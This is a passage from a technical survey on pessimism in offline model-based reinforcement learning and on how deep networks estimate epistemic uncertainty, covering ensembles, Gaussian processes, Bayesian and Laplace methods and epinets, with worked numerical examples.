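Better uncertainty estimates have improved some pessimistic agents, especially in tasks with varied or scarce records. But several well-known methods seem to succeed partly for other reasons, and two methods published in 2026 do about as well on simulated running robots without a penalty for uncertainty. Nearly all the evidence on both sides is average scores, which rare disasters barely change.

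### Which penalties track real errors?

MOPO and MOReL both penalise uncertainty about the simulator but measure it differently. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) compared six such measures with the simulator's true errors in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained ensembles on one D4RL dataset for a robot and tested them on data from other policies controlling the same robot. A rank correlation of 1 between a measure and the errors would mean that both ranked the steps in the same order, and 0 would mean that the rankings were unrelated.

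For the hopping robot, the ensemble's standard deviation had a correlation of 0.79. This measure combines the networks' disagreement with the noise each network predicts. MOReL's measure had a correlation of 0.77 and MOPO's had 0.71, while two other measures had only 0.36 and 0.11.

The second test was closer to what a pessimistic agent faces. Lu and colleagues trained policies in the simulator without a penalty, so the policies could exploit its mistakes. The researchers then took the five policies whose simulated returns most exceeded their real ones and replayed each simulated step in the real environment. The correlation for the ensemble's standard deviation stayed at 0.79 for the hopping robot but fell from 0.82 to 0.61 for the cheetah, so for the cheetah the measure was much less reliable on the errors that policies had learned to exploit.

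Errors came in spikes during a simulated run rather than growing steadily, and the simulation often returned to realistic states after a spike. When Lu and colleagues used the measures to flag the worst 1% of errors, the best measure had an average precision of 0.27, so roughly three in four flags were false. That is far better than the 0.01 expected by chance, but an agent that avoided every flagged action would avoid many harmless ones.

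Lu and colleagues also ran an automated search over the type of measure, the weight of the penalty, the number of networks and the length of the simulated runs. It raised the average D4RL score from MOPO's 34 to 65. The search chose an ensemble measure for nine of the twelve datasets, which suggests that better estimates helped. But on the hopping dataset that mixes expert and mediocre runs, it kept MOPO's own measure and still raised the score from 25 to 106, with a far heavier penalty and simulated runs of 43 steps instead of at most 5. MOPO's low score on that dataset was therefore not due to the type of measure it used.

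### Pessimism that turns into optimism

A cleaner experiment changes only how the agent computes its uncertainty. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) did this in *Why So Pessimistic?* for agents that learn values directly from the records. They show that a pessimistic target shared by all the value networks, as in An and colleagues' methods, can make some values too high.

This can happen because training a network on one situation also changes its predictions for others, sometimes in the opposite direction. Suppose a recorded action leads to situation B, and lowering that action's value raises the network's prediction for situation A by half as much. The networks' estimates have a standard deviation of 0.4 at B and 0.1 at A, and the agent subtracts one standard deviation as its penalty. With γ = 0.9, the penalty at B lowers the recorded action's value by 0.36, which raises the prediction at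 A by 0.18. The agent subtracts 0.1 at A, so A ends up 0.08 higher than it would have been without pessimism.

The remedy is to let each network learn from its own estimate of the next step and to subtract the penalty only at the end. The disagreement about B then carries over to A. If the networks' errors at A and B are independent, the standard deviation at A grows to

$$\sqrt{0.1^2 + (0.9\times 0.5\times 0.4)^2} \approx 0.21$$

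and the agent subtracts all of it.

Ghasemipour and colleagues prove the general result for extremely wide networks. Let δ be the part of a network's random initial guess that fitting the records does not remove, and let C describe how strongly the prediction for each next situation depends on each recorded one. With $B = 1 + \gamma C + \gamma^2 C^2 + \dots$, the two penalties are

$$\text{independent targets: } \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[(B\delta)^2\right]} \qquad\qquad \text{shared targets: } B\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\delta^2\right]}$$

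A square root is never negative, so independent targets can only lower a value. But B can contain negative numbers, and multiplying by them can turn the shared penalty into a bonus. Ghasemipour and colleagues generated 1,000 small random problems and left out those in which the calculation would diverge. In 221 of them, at least one situation received a bonus.

They built the remedy into a program called MSG, whose policy maximises a lower confidence bound. The hardest test was a set of mazes that a simulated four-legged robot had to cross from corner to corner. The only reward was 1 for reaching the goal, and the records showed the robot following arbitrary paths, so the agent had to combine parts of different runs into a route. On the two datasets for the largest maze, MSG with 64 networks scored 73 and 71. The best earlier standard method scored 40 and 48, and CQL scored 16 and 15.

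With shared targets, the same program failed completely in the harder mazes, whether it had 4 networks or 64. The two versions differ by only two lines of code, so this is strong evidence that the way an agent computes its uncertainty can determine whether it succeeds. The effect was weaker for the running robots. With 4 networks, a shared minimum did as well as independent targets, but with 64 it did much worse on 7 of 12 datasets.

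MSG's success does not mean that its uncertainty estimates were well calibrated. The agent subtracted four or eight standard deviations from its mean value estimate, depending on the task. If the estimates were calibrated and normally distributed, a value would fall at least four standard deviations below the mean about once in 30,000 cases, and at least eight below less than once in a thousand trillion. It seems more likely that the networks' disagreement was useful for comparing actions but too small as a measure of error, and that tuning the number of standard deviations made up for this.

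On narrow datasets, such as recordings of an expert, MSG also needed an extra term like CQL's to keep it close to the recorded actions. Ghasemipour and colleagues think this is because an ensemble cannot evaluate bad actions if the data contains none. A greenhouse agent that learns from a gardener who never made a mistake would have this problem.

Ensembles that need less computation did not work as well. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried three designs in which the networks share most of their parameters. In one of them, as in Nguyen and colleagues' later network, each member has only small adjustments to shared weights. All three designs had estimated uncertainty well in ordinary prediction tasks, but in the mazes they failed with most settings.

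### Using caution more selectively

A better estimate can also help by removing needless caution. Suppose one value network assigns a value of 1 to feed 1 and 0 to feed 2, and another assigns the reverse. Under either network, a policy that chooses between the feeds by coin toss is worth 0.5. An and colleagues' SAC-N takes the lowest value for each feed separately, so it rates this policy at 0, although neither network assigns 0 to both feeds.

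*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* replaces these separate minimums with the worst case over a set of value lists, each covering all the actions. This is closer to the ideal agent, which also compares whole models. In tests with a simulated lunar lander, the data came from policies with different attitudes to risk, so they left different actions unexplored. With 1,000 recorded steps, SAC-N scored 69 and the new method scored 97. With 100,000 steps, SAC-N scored 98 and versions of the new method scored 104 to 107. In a simpler task, balancing a pole on a cart, the new method led by three points with 1,000 steps and had no lead with 100,000.

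In small test problems, the method did better when its set covered 90% of the sampled value lists than when it covered all of them. Dropping the outliers probably removed some unreasonably pessimistic predictions. But if an outlier correctly predicts a disaster, dropping it removes the protection that the ideal agent gets from a β close to 1. The method still trains all its estimates on a shared pessimistic target, so Ghasemipour and colleagues' objection may apply to it.

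*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) applies selective caution to agents that learn by trial and error. Its agent has a *safety critic*, a network that predicts the future harm from an action, such as driving into a hazard. An older design, the conservative safety critic, raises its harm estimates generally, which can make safe and dangerous actions hard to tell apart. The new critic raises them most where it is uncertain and the predicted harm is above average.

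In a task where a simulated car must press buttons among many hazards, the new agent earned a reward of 7.7 with an average cost of 6.3 per episode. The agent with the conservative critic earned 6.5 at a cost of 6.5, and an agent without a safety critic earned 7.5 at a cost of 10.3. In an easier version, the new critic cut costs by nearly 40% compared with having no critic. Both older kinds of safety critic had slightly lower costs, so the new critic's main gain there was more reward at a similar level of safety.

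Part of the gain came from a step that estimates the cost of an unfamiliar situation by averaging the costs of the nearest familiar ones. This is sensible near a known hazard. But when a danger is unlike anything the agent has experienced, averaging still relies on unfamiliar situations being like familiar ones, an assumption that a pessimistic agent is supposed to avoid.

### When the simulator is perfect

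Uncertainty penalties may also work for a reason their designers didn't intend. Programs like MOPO stop each simulated run after a few steps, before prediction errors can build up. Suppose a greenhouse simulation starts from recorded days and runs for five days, and extreme humidity takes all five to reach. The program learns how the greenhouse gets that humid but never simulates what happens next. It still needs a value for the humid greenhouse to rate the actions that lead there, so it uses its network's estimate, which nothing corrects. If the estimate is too high, the policy steers towards extreme humidity.

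In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned simulator with an exact one to test how much this matters. If simulator errors were the main problem, scores should have risen. They tested MOBILE, at the time the best method with an uncertainty penalty. An exact simulator has no uncertainty, so the penalty is always zero. The table compares MOBILE with RAVL, the remedy that Sims and colleagues propose.

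| Records used | MOBILE, learned simulator | MOBILE, exact simulator | RAVL, learned simulator | RAVL, exact simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, partly trained policy | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, partly trained policy | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, partly trained policy and expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker, partly trained policy | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |

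Other methods that penalise uncertainty about the simulator should fail in the same way, because their penalties would also be zero. Without a penalty, the value estimates exploded even in a learned simulator. Simulator errors could explain this only if the simulated rewards were around 100 million, but they stayed below 10. In a simple two-dimensional task with an exact simulator, correcting the values of 0.4% of the states the program met fixed the problem.

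Sims and colleagues conclude that the older penalties worked mostly by accident. A simulator's uncertainty tends to be higher far from the records, and states that can be reached only at the last step also tend to be far from the records. Penalizing uncertainty therefore also discourages the agent from going to those states.

RAVL does not penalize uncertainty about the simulator. Instead, it trains an ensemble of value networks on their lowest estimate and adds the term from EDAC that makes them disagree more. This is still pessimism, but the uncertainty is about how much a state is worth rather than what will happen next. The method still needs a good uncertainty estimate, because the networks must disagree about states whose values they have never learned. RAVL's networks share their targets, so the flaw that Ghasemipour and colleagues found evidently does not ruin every task.

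Sims and colleagues point out that simulators learned from the standard benchmarks are very accurate. But a greenhouse model built from one mild winter might be badly wrong about frost, and RAVL could train a policy on those wrong predictions without penalty. Sims and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of pessimism where simulator errors matter.

### Planning on the average

If short simulated runs cause much of the trouble, longer runs might make the penalty unnecessary. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, built an agent called NEUBAY on this idea. After H simulated steps, the network's estimate of the reward still to come is multiplied by $\gamma^H$. With γ = 0.99, the estimate keeps 95% of its weight after 5 steps and 5% after 300.

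NEUBAY trains 100 world-models and treats them as equally probable. Each simulated run uses a single model and stops when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the records. MOReL also stops runs at high uncertainty, but it gives a large negative reward there, whereas NEUBAY uses its ordinary estimate of future value. NEUBAY's policy maximises the average return over the models. It also takes the history so far as input, so it can infer which model fits the environment it is in.

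Ni and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a choice between two slot machines over 100 rounds. The records cover only machine 1, which pays out half the time. With a strong enough penalty, a pessimistic agent plays machine 1 in every round. An agent that plans on the average briefly tries machine 2 and keeps playing it if it pays more, so it risks a small loss for a chance at a large gain. But a bad round does no lasting harm, whereas a trial of a plant feed might kill every plant.

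On D4RL's running robots, NEUBAY averaged 80.1, compared with 83.6 for the best pessimistic method. It had the best average score on 7 of 33 datasets from several benchmarks. It did well when the data was poor or fairly varied, but was among the best methods on only 3 of the 15 datasets with mediocre policies and narrow coverage. In the mazes, it averaged 28.8, while the best pessimistic method with a learned simulator averaged 64.9.

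Long runs mattered most. When Ni and colleagues stopped runs at a lower level of disagreement, which 10% of the recorded steps exceeded, the average score on the running robots fell from 80.1 to 22.5. The remaining steps were all more reliable, but because the runs were shorter, the agent depended more on its guesses about the future. This supports Sims and colleagues' explanation.

Adding a small uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY barely changed its average score, and a large one reduced it to 57.4. But for the hopping robot with data from a partly trained policy, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. In the mazes where NEUBAY had some success, penalties cut its average from 43.2 to 12 or less. Pessimism alone doesn't explain this drop, since MSG was also pessimistic and succeeded in mazes. However, MSG was pessimistic about values, whereas NEUBAY's penalty applied to the predictions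 of a simulator that modeled the mazes poorly.

NEUBAY also needs a good posterior. Its average score on the running robots fell to 71.6 when it used 20 models instead of 100, and to 65.9 when it used 5. Even 100 equally weighted models cannot represent a one-in-a-thousand chance of danger.

*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes its method, PSPO, as "pessimism-free". PSPO draws simulated steps from ten world-models according to changing weights. Across 18 D4RL datasets, it averaged 91.2 and had the highest score on 13. The best rival, a pessimistic method that also uses a distribution over models, averaged 88.2.

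However, PSPO has another way of staying near the records. It penalises the KL divergence between its policy and the one that produced the data. In theory, the resulting policy is

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \mu(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$$

where μ is the recorded policy and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the new greenhouse feed makes up 1% of the records and has an estimated value of 0.9, while the usual feed has 0.6. With α = 0.1, the agent would use the new feed about 17% of the time, however many trials lie behind the estimate. It would never take an action that the recorded policy never takes. This is a stricter rule about untried actions than most uncertainty penalties impose, although a neural network will follow it only approximately. Removing the KL penalty lowered the scores on every type of dataset, by up to 79%.

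PSPO's weights also differ from an ordinary posterior. PSPO trains its models on the records, but then gives more weight to those whose predictions agree with its current value estimates, not those that predicted the data best. If those estimates are wrong, a model that has the same error may get more weight. On the cheetah datasets, the weights were so uneven that the ten models were equivalent to no more than about two. Making the weights equal lowered scores by up to 68%, which shows that they matter but not that they are accurate probabilities.

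An agent that plans for the average case can also start from a pessimistic policy. *Reflect-then-Plan* (Jeong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a policy from a conservative offline method. As the agent acts, it updates its beliefs about the environment and searches for plans that improve on that policy. This raised the scores of several conservative methods and helped when the environment changed after training.

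The best degree of pessimism depends on the task the agent will face. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies with different degrees of pessimism, then let them continue learning in the real environment. The most pessimistic policy did best when the task stayed the same, and the most optimistic did best when the task had changed. The paper therefore recommends keeping a pool of policies and trying them out to learn which to use, but this is safe only if mistakes do little harm.

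### Average scores and rare disasters

None of these studies compared better and worse uncertainty estimates by counting irreversible failures. Average scores can favour the riskier policy. For example, a policy that usually scores 110 but has a 1% chance of failing immediately and scoring 0 averages 108.9, so it ranks above one that always scores 108.

The number of test runs is also small. Ni and colleagues evaluated NEUBAY on the running robots with six training runs per dataset and 20 test episodes per run. Even if none of those 120 episodes had ended in failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2.5%. Researchers also commonly tune a method's settings by trying its policies in the test environment, where a simulated robot can fall any number of times. Ni and colleagues did this for two of NEUBAY's settings on every dataset.

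Many benchmark tasks give a cautious agent little to avoid. In the mazes, the worst outcome is failing to reach the goal, which earns the same reward as standing still. Falling is a real failure for the hopping robot, but the records of random and partly trained policies contain many falls. The agent can therefore learn about falls from data, whereas the ideal agent's safety theorem is about events that have never happened.

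Planning on the average gives such events little weight by design. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that would reduce a value of 0.6 to 0 lowers the expected value by only 0.0006, so the agent will accept the risk for any larger gain. Ni and colleagues themselves suggest restoring uncertainty penalties where safety is critical.

Bethell and colleagues come closest to testing safety, because they measure the cost of violations separately from reward. But they report the average cost per episode, which is the same for ten episodes with a cost of 6 each as for nine with no cost and one with a cost of 60.

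## How do deep networks estimate their own uncertainty?

A neural network gives an answer for every input, even one unlike anything in its training data. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (Miani, 2026) gives the example of a network trained to tell cats from dogs, which still returns an answer for a picture of a pizza. Because the answer alone doesn't show how well the data supports it, most methods of measuring epistemic uncertainty either compare several models that fit the same data or measure how far an input lies from the data.

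### What an output probability measures

A network that chooses between two classes usually computes a score s and converts it into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Training pushes p towards the class frequencies in the training data, so p can become a good estimate of aleatoric uncertainty in familiar situations. In unfamiliar situations, p depends on how the learned function happens to extrapolate beyond that data.

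Suppose a greenhouse program is trained to predict leaf mould using records from nights with a humidity between 60% and 80%. It learns the score s = 0.2 × (humidity − 70), which the logistic function converts into a probability. At 75% humidity, it gives mould a probability of 0.73, which many records may support. At 95%, it gives 0.993, although it has no records of such nights. It is more confident there only because the score keeps rising in a straight line with humidity. Many large networks have the same problem, because their most common building blocks make their scores follow straight lines far from the data.

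Rescaling the probabilities doesn't solve this. *Temperature scaling* divides every score by one number, chosen to improve calibration on held-out data. If that number is 2, the probabilities become 0.62 and 0.92, and the program is still more confident about the humidity that wasn't in its training data. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, conclude that such corrections improve calibration on familiar data but don't make a model's uncertainty reflect what it hasn't learned.

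A designer could instead train the network to predict its own error, as MOPO does with its standard deviations. Miani shows how this can fail, using a network that turns points on a plane into small images of handwritten digits and predicts a variance for each pixel. Near the training points, the variances were well calibrated, with high values along the edges of the digits. But the lowest variance on the plane was in a corner far from all the data, because the variance was another output that the network had to extrapolate. When Miani instead trained a distribution over the network's parameters and measured how much the resulting images differed, the uncertainty was high away from the data, as it should be.

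### Splitting the uncertainty of three predictions

Suppose three networks estimate the probability that plants will thrive on a new feed as 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. For another feed, all three estimate 0.5. Both averages are 0.5, so a program that reports only the average treats the feeds alike.

The usual way to separate them is by *entropy*, which measures the uncertainty of a yes-or-no outcome in bits:

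$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

It is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. The entropy of the average prediction measures total uncertainty. The average of the members' own entropies estimates the aleatoric part, and the difference estimates the epistemic part:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\text{MI}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

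MI stands for *mutual information*, which here is how much we would expect to learn about which member is right by seeing the outcome. For the first feed, the member entropies are 0.469, 1 and 0.469, with an average of 0.646, so the epistemic part is 0.354 bits. Variances divide in the same way:

| | Members predict 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | Members all predict 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Total entropy (bits) | 1 | 1 |
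| Aleatoric part | 0.646 | 1 |
| Epistemic part | 0.354 | 0 |
| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Aleatoric part | 0.143 | 0.25 |
| Epistemic part | 0.107 | 0 |

Suppose a thriving plant earns a reward of 1 and a dead one earns 0. A pessimistic agent that uses the lowest prediction rates the first feed at 0.1 and the second at 0.5. If it instead uses a lower confidence bound of the mean minus one standard deviation, it rates them at 0.17 and 0.5. The epistemic part of the second feed's uncertainty is 0, but this doesn't prove that the feed's effects are random, because all three networks may have made the same mistake.

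Gillis and Trappenberg discuss several objections to mutual information, including that it can be too low when members make vague but different predictions. An alternative averages the KL divergence over all pairs of members, which gives 0.85 bits for the first feed. This measure responds more strongly to disagreement but can be unstable. If the lowest prediction falls from 0.1 to 0.001, mutual information rises from 0.35 to 0.50, while the pairwise measure rises from 0.85 to 2.0. The pairwise measure grows without limit as one member's probability approaches zero.

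The split also depends on what information the model receives. Suppose half the bags of a feed are contaminated. A program that can't see batch numbers must treat the resulting deaths as random, but one that can see them can learn which bags are safe.

In reinforcement learning, a learned distribution of *returns* describes the randomness of the environment, as *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) points out. Epistemic uncertainty is how much the average return differs between plausible world-models.

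### Gaussian processes

With a *Gaussian process*, a computer can apply Bayes' rule exactly and compute the uncertainty of each prediction. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. The designer supplies an expected value m(x) for each input x and a *kernel* k(x, x′), the covariance between the function's values at x and x′. When the covariance is high, measuring the function at one input gives a lot of information about its value at the other.

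Suppose there are n training inputs X with measured values y, and each measurement has noise with variance λ. Let $K_{XX}$ be the n × n table of covariances between the training inputs, and $K_{xX}$ the row of covariances between a new input x and the training inputs. The posterior mean and variance at x are

$$\mu_x = m(x) + K_{xX}\,(K_{XX}+\lambda I)^{-1}(y-m_X)$$

$$\sigma_x^2 = k(x,x) - K_{xX}\,(K_{XX}+\lambda I)^{-1}K_{Xx} + \lambda$$

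where I is the identity matrix. The final λ is the noise in a new measurement, which is aleatoric, so a pessimistic agent should leave it out of its penalty.

With a single measurement, the matrices become ordinary numbers. Suppose the prior mean is 0, the prior variance is 1, λ is 0.1, and the measured value is 1. At an input whose covariance with the measured input is 0.8, the mean is 0.8/1.1 ≈ 0.73 and the epistemic variance is 1 − 0.64/1.1 ≈ 0.42. At a covariance of 0.3, the mean is 0.27 and the epistemic variance is 0.92. An input with a covariance of 0 keeps its prior mean of 0 and variance of 1.

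The inverse matrix is hard to compute for large datasets. With n measurements, the standard method clears n columns one at a time, adjusting up to n rows of up to n numbers for each. The work therefore grows with n³, so doubling the data makes the calculation take eight times as long. The matrix also has n² entries, which is about 1.7 trillion numbers for 1.3 million measurements.

To reduce this cost, Cohen, Daulton and Osborne (2022), in *Log-Linear-Time Gaussian Processes Using Binary Tree Kernels*, designed a kernel that makes the matrix easy to invert. Cohen developed it for pessimistic agents. The method first scales every input coordinate to lie between 0 and 1 and writes it in binary. It then arranges the bits of all the coordinates in one string of length q, in an order that it learns from the data. Each string describes a path down a binary tree, with 0 for left and 1 for right,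 so every data point ends up on a leaf. The covariance of two points depends only on how many leading bits they share:

$$k(x,x') = \sum_{i=1}^{q} w_i\,[\text{the first } i \text{ bits of } x \text{ and } x' \text{ agree}]$$

The bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise, and the method learns the nonnegative weights $w_i$. The deepest common ancestor of two leaves determines their covariance. In a tree with three levels and weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, two points have a covariance of 0.3 if they share only the first bit, 0.8 if they share only the first two, and 0 if they differ in the first.

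Each level of the tree divides the n points into groups and adds the same number to the covariance of every pair within a group. A program can therefore multiply the covariance matrix by a vector by adding up the vector's entries in each group and passing the total back to the group's members. This takes about n operations per level, instead of n² in total. Because the groups at each level are subdivisions of the groups above, the program can build the matrix's inverse level by level, from the smallest groups to the largest. It first has to sort the points, which takes time proportional to n log n. Memory use grows in proportion to n.

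Cohen and colleagues compared the kernel with standard methods on twelve prediction problems. An ensemble of 20 trees had the best *negative log-likelihood* on six of them. This score is lower when a method gave more probability to the values that actually occurred, so it depends on the stated uncertainty as well as the prediction. These are four of the results, with a common smooth kernel, the Matérn, for comparison:

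| Dataset | Data points | Binary tree ensemble | Matérn kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| HouseElec | 1,311,539 | −2.57 | −0.15 |
| 3DRoad | 278,319 | −0.25 | 0.91 |
| Buzz | 373,280 | 1.20 | 0.27 |
| Kin40k | 25,600 | 0.87 | −0.26 |

On the largest dataset, the binary tree method took about two hours on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated ten hours for the Matérn kernel, but it was usually slower on the smaller datasets. On Kin40k, its typical prediction error was almost six times that of the Matérn kernel, so the tree clearly described that data poorly. Cohen and colleagues have no good way to tell which kernel will suit a problem except by trying both.

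The tree also divides space at arbitrary places. Coordinates of 0.499 and 0.501 differ in their first binary digit, so if that digit comes first in the string, the method treats the two points as unrelated. Averaging over trees with different bit orders reduces this problem. Predictions are constant within each small cell, so a program cannot follow their slope to find a better action.

A larger problem for a pessimistic agent is that, once the kernel is fixed, the variance doesn't depend on the measured values y, so a shocking result reduces the uncertainty as much as an expected one. If the kernel treats a poisonous feed as similar to the usual one, many good results with the usual feed will make the agent confident about the poisonous one. Few designers could write down a suitable kernel for images or long histories. Deep networks can learn which inputs are similar, but calculating their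 posterior is much harder.

### Uncertainty over a network's weights

A *Bayesian neural network* has a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers that training normally sets to single values. It predicts by averaging over the posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, \text{data}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid \text{data})\, dw$$

A network with two weights shows what the approximations can lose. Let its prediction be w₁ + w₂ for the old feed and w₁ − w₂ for the new one. Before any data, each weight has an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One measurement of the old feed, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, fixes the sum to within about 0.1 but gives no information about the difference. The correct standard deviation of the prediction for the new feed is therefore still √2, about 1.41.

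*Sampling* methods move through the possible weights, usually by combining training steps with random noise, and spend more time where the posterior is higher. With enough time and a suitable correction, their samples come from the exact posterior. This takes so long in large networks that researchers mainly use sampling as a standard for judging faster methods. Gillis and Trappenberg report that these faster methods often give substantially different results.

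*Variational* methods choose a simple family of distributions and search for the member closest to the posterior, as measured by the KL divergence. The most common choice gives each weight an independent normal distribution, which only doubles the number of parameters. In the two-weight network, each weight gets a standard deviation of 0.1, because the measurement allows it to vary only that much when the other is fixed. The standard deviation for the new feed is then 0.14, a tenth of the correct value. It is too small because independent distributions cannot represent that the weights can change a lot in opposite directions and still fit the data.

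The *Laplace approximation* starts from a trained network with weights w*. It measures how sharply the training loss rises in each direction around w* and fits a normal distribution over the weights that is narrow where the loss is steep and wide where it is flat. To get the uncertainty of a prediction, *laplax* (2025), a software library, either samples weights and runs the network on each sample, or treats the network as linear in its weights near w*. In the linear case, the variance of a prediction is $J\Sigma J^{\top}$, where Σ is the covariance of the weights and J lists the slope of the prediction with respect to each weight. In the two-weight network, this gives exactly the correct value, 1.41.

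For a network with 300 million weights, Σ would have 9 × 10¹⁶ entries. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) notes that the exact calculation is infeasible and often produces a matrix that is not a valid covariance, because the loss may curve downwards in some directions. Programs therefore use simplified matrices or apply the method only to the last layer. A last-layer method treats everything the earlier layers have learned as certain. If those layers represent the poisonous feed and the safe one identically, uncertainty in the last layer cannot distinguish them.

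*Monte Carlo dropout* is simpler still. Many networks train with dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. If dropout stays on after training, the spread of, say, thirty predictions for the same input can serve as an uncertainty estimate. This spread depends partly on the dropout rate. If a prediction is the sum of a hundred equal contributions, each with a 10% chance of being switched off, it will vary by about 3% whether the network was trained on ten records or ten million, unless training changes how the contributions are shared out. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) extends the idea to large vision models by randomly skipping whole blocks of layers.

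Another weakness of dropout, Laplace and most variational methods is that they explore only the neighbourhood of one solution, although a large network can usually fit the same data in many quite different ways. They can therefore miss solutions that fit equally well but give different predictions for unfamiliar inputs.

### Bayesian methods for large networks

Miani addresses the problem of weights that move together. In a large network, many small combined changes to the weights leave every prediction on the training data the same. Miani's distribution gives the directions of these changes a variance of 1 and all other directions a variance of 0. In the two-weight network, this fixes the sum of the weights and gives the correct standard deviation for the new feed, 1.41.

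The method never stores the covariance matrix. It starts from a random change to all the weights and goes through the training data in batches, removing whatever part of the change would alter the predictions for each batch. It repeats this until almost nothing is left to remove. For example, a random change of 1.3 to w₁ and 0.5 to w₂ would raise the prediction for the old feed by 1.8. Subtracting 0.9 from both changes leaves 0.4 and −0.4, which doesn't affect the prediction for the old feed but changes the one for the new feed by 0.8. Miani reports that the method is better calibrated than several established ones and uses a practical amount of memory, though the repeated passes through the data take time.

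This method treats any direction that the data affects as fully known, so one noisy trial of a feed can remove as much uncertainty as a thousand. Miani calls the underlying assumptions "arguably extreme". A pessimistic agent would have to add back the uncertainty that comes from small samples. VIKING, a 2025 method that Miani describes, uses the same procedure but learns two variances from the data instead of fixing them at 1 and 0. With the same memory budget, VIKING outperformed IVON, the leading method with independent weights, but was notably slower.

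Other recent work treats the weights as independent and focuses on scaling to large networks. *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) fits a variational distribution to image networks with 43 million and 305 million weights. It starts from publicly available trained weights because training networks this large from scratch would be very difficult. Its accuracy was about the same as a standard variational method's, and its calibration was better.

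For the largest models, researchers often keep the trained weights fixed and model uncertainty only in an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that tunes the model for a task. A layer that connects 4,096 inputs to 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights. A typical low-rank adapter represents the change to those weights as the product of two thin matrices, which together have only 65,536 weights if each is eight wide. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark for such methods, includes a method that trains an adapter in the ordinary way and then applies the Laplace approximation to it. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) instead trains a low-rank distribution over the weights from the start, so it doesn't need to measure the curvature of the loss.

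Using an adapter makes the calculation manageable by treating the original model as certain. But if the original model has learned something false about an unfamiliar situation, and no change to the adapter corrects it, the estimated uncertainty will not reflect the error.

### Ensembles and random priors

A *deep ensemble* is a group of networks of the same kind, usually about five, each trained from different random starting weights. Each training run tends to end in a different region of the possible weights, so the ensemble does not rely on approximating the posterior around one solution. This spread is probably the main reason ensembles do so well. Gillis and Trappenberg call them the de facto gold standard for uncertainty in deep learning.

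In the two-weight network, an ensemble finds the right answer without using a matrix if each member's starting weights come from the prior. Training on the old feed raises or lowers both weights by the same amount until their sum fits the measurement, so their difference never changes. The members then agree about the old feed, but their predictions for the new one keep their initial standard deviation of 1.41.

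Larger networks may not preserve this initial disagreement. If every greenhouse record shows a reward of 0.6, all the members may learn to predict 0.6 for everything, including feeds that nobody has tried. *Randomised priors* prevent this by adding a fixed random network to each member. Training adjusts only the rest of the member, so that the two parts together match the records.

For example, one member's fixed network gives 0.2 for the old feed and −0.3 for the new one. Its trainable part learns to add 0.4 for the old feed, so the member predicts 0.6. Another member's fixed network gives −0.1 and 0.2, so its trainable part learns to add 0.7 for the old feed, and this member also predicts 0.6. If each trainable part adds the same amount for the new feed as for the old one, the two members predict 0.1 and 0.9 for the new feed. A similar method, *anchored ensembling*, pulls each member's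 weights towards its own random draw from the prior.

How much the members disagree then depends on the size the designer chooses for the random networks. This choice is a prior, and an agent whose random networks are too small will be overconfident. Leaving the disagreement to chance during training also amounts to choosing a prior, but one that nobody has examined.

An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much memory and computation to train and use as a single network, which is a serious obstacle for networks with billions of weights. Some designs reduce these demands by having members share most of their weights, but they often lose the benefit of using an ensemble. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2026 study of BatchEnsemble, whose members differ only by small multiplicative adjustments to shared weights. In that study, Zamyatin and colleagues found that the members computed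 nearly identical functions and behaved more like a single model. This could explain why such designs failed in Ghasemipour and colleagues' mazes. Gillis and Trappenberg also report evidence that even nominally independent members disagree less as networks grow.

An *epistemic neural network* replaces the separate members with a random input. The paper that introduced the idea in 2021 adds a small network, the *epinet*, to an ordinary one:

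$$f(x,z) = \text{base}(x) + \text{epinet}(\phi(x), z)$$

Here φ(x) is the base network's internal description of the input, and z is a list of random numbers called the *index*. Each value of z acts like one member of an ensemble, so drawing new values can create thousands of members while running the large base network only once per input. Part of the epinet is set randomly and then stays fixed, like a randomised prior.

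To predict several outcomes jointly, the program uses the same z for all of them. In the earlier example of two identical images, if the network is unsure only because it lacks data, half the values of z might give both copies the first label and the other half might give both the second. If the image itself is ambiguous, every z gives each label a probability of one half.

The epinet needs little compute because it reuses the features that the base network computes for each input. As with last-layer methods, its uncertainty estimates therefore cannot reflect differences between inputs that those features leave out.

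### Measures of novelty

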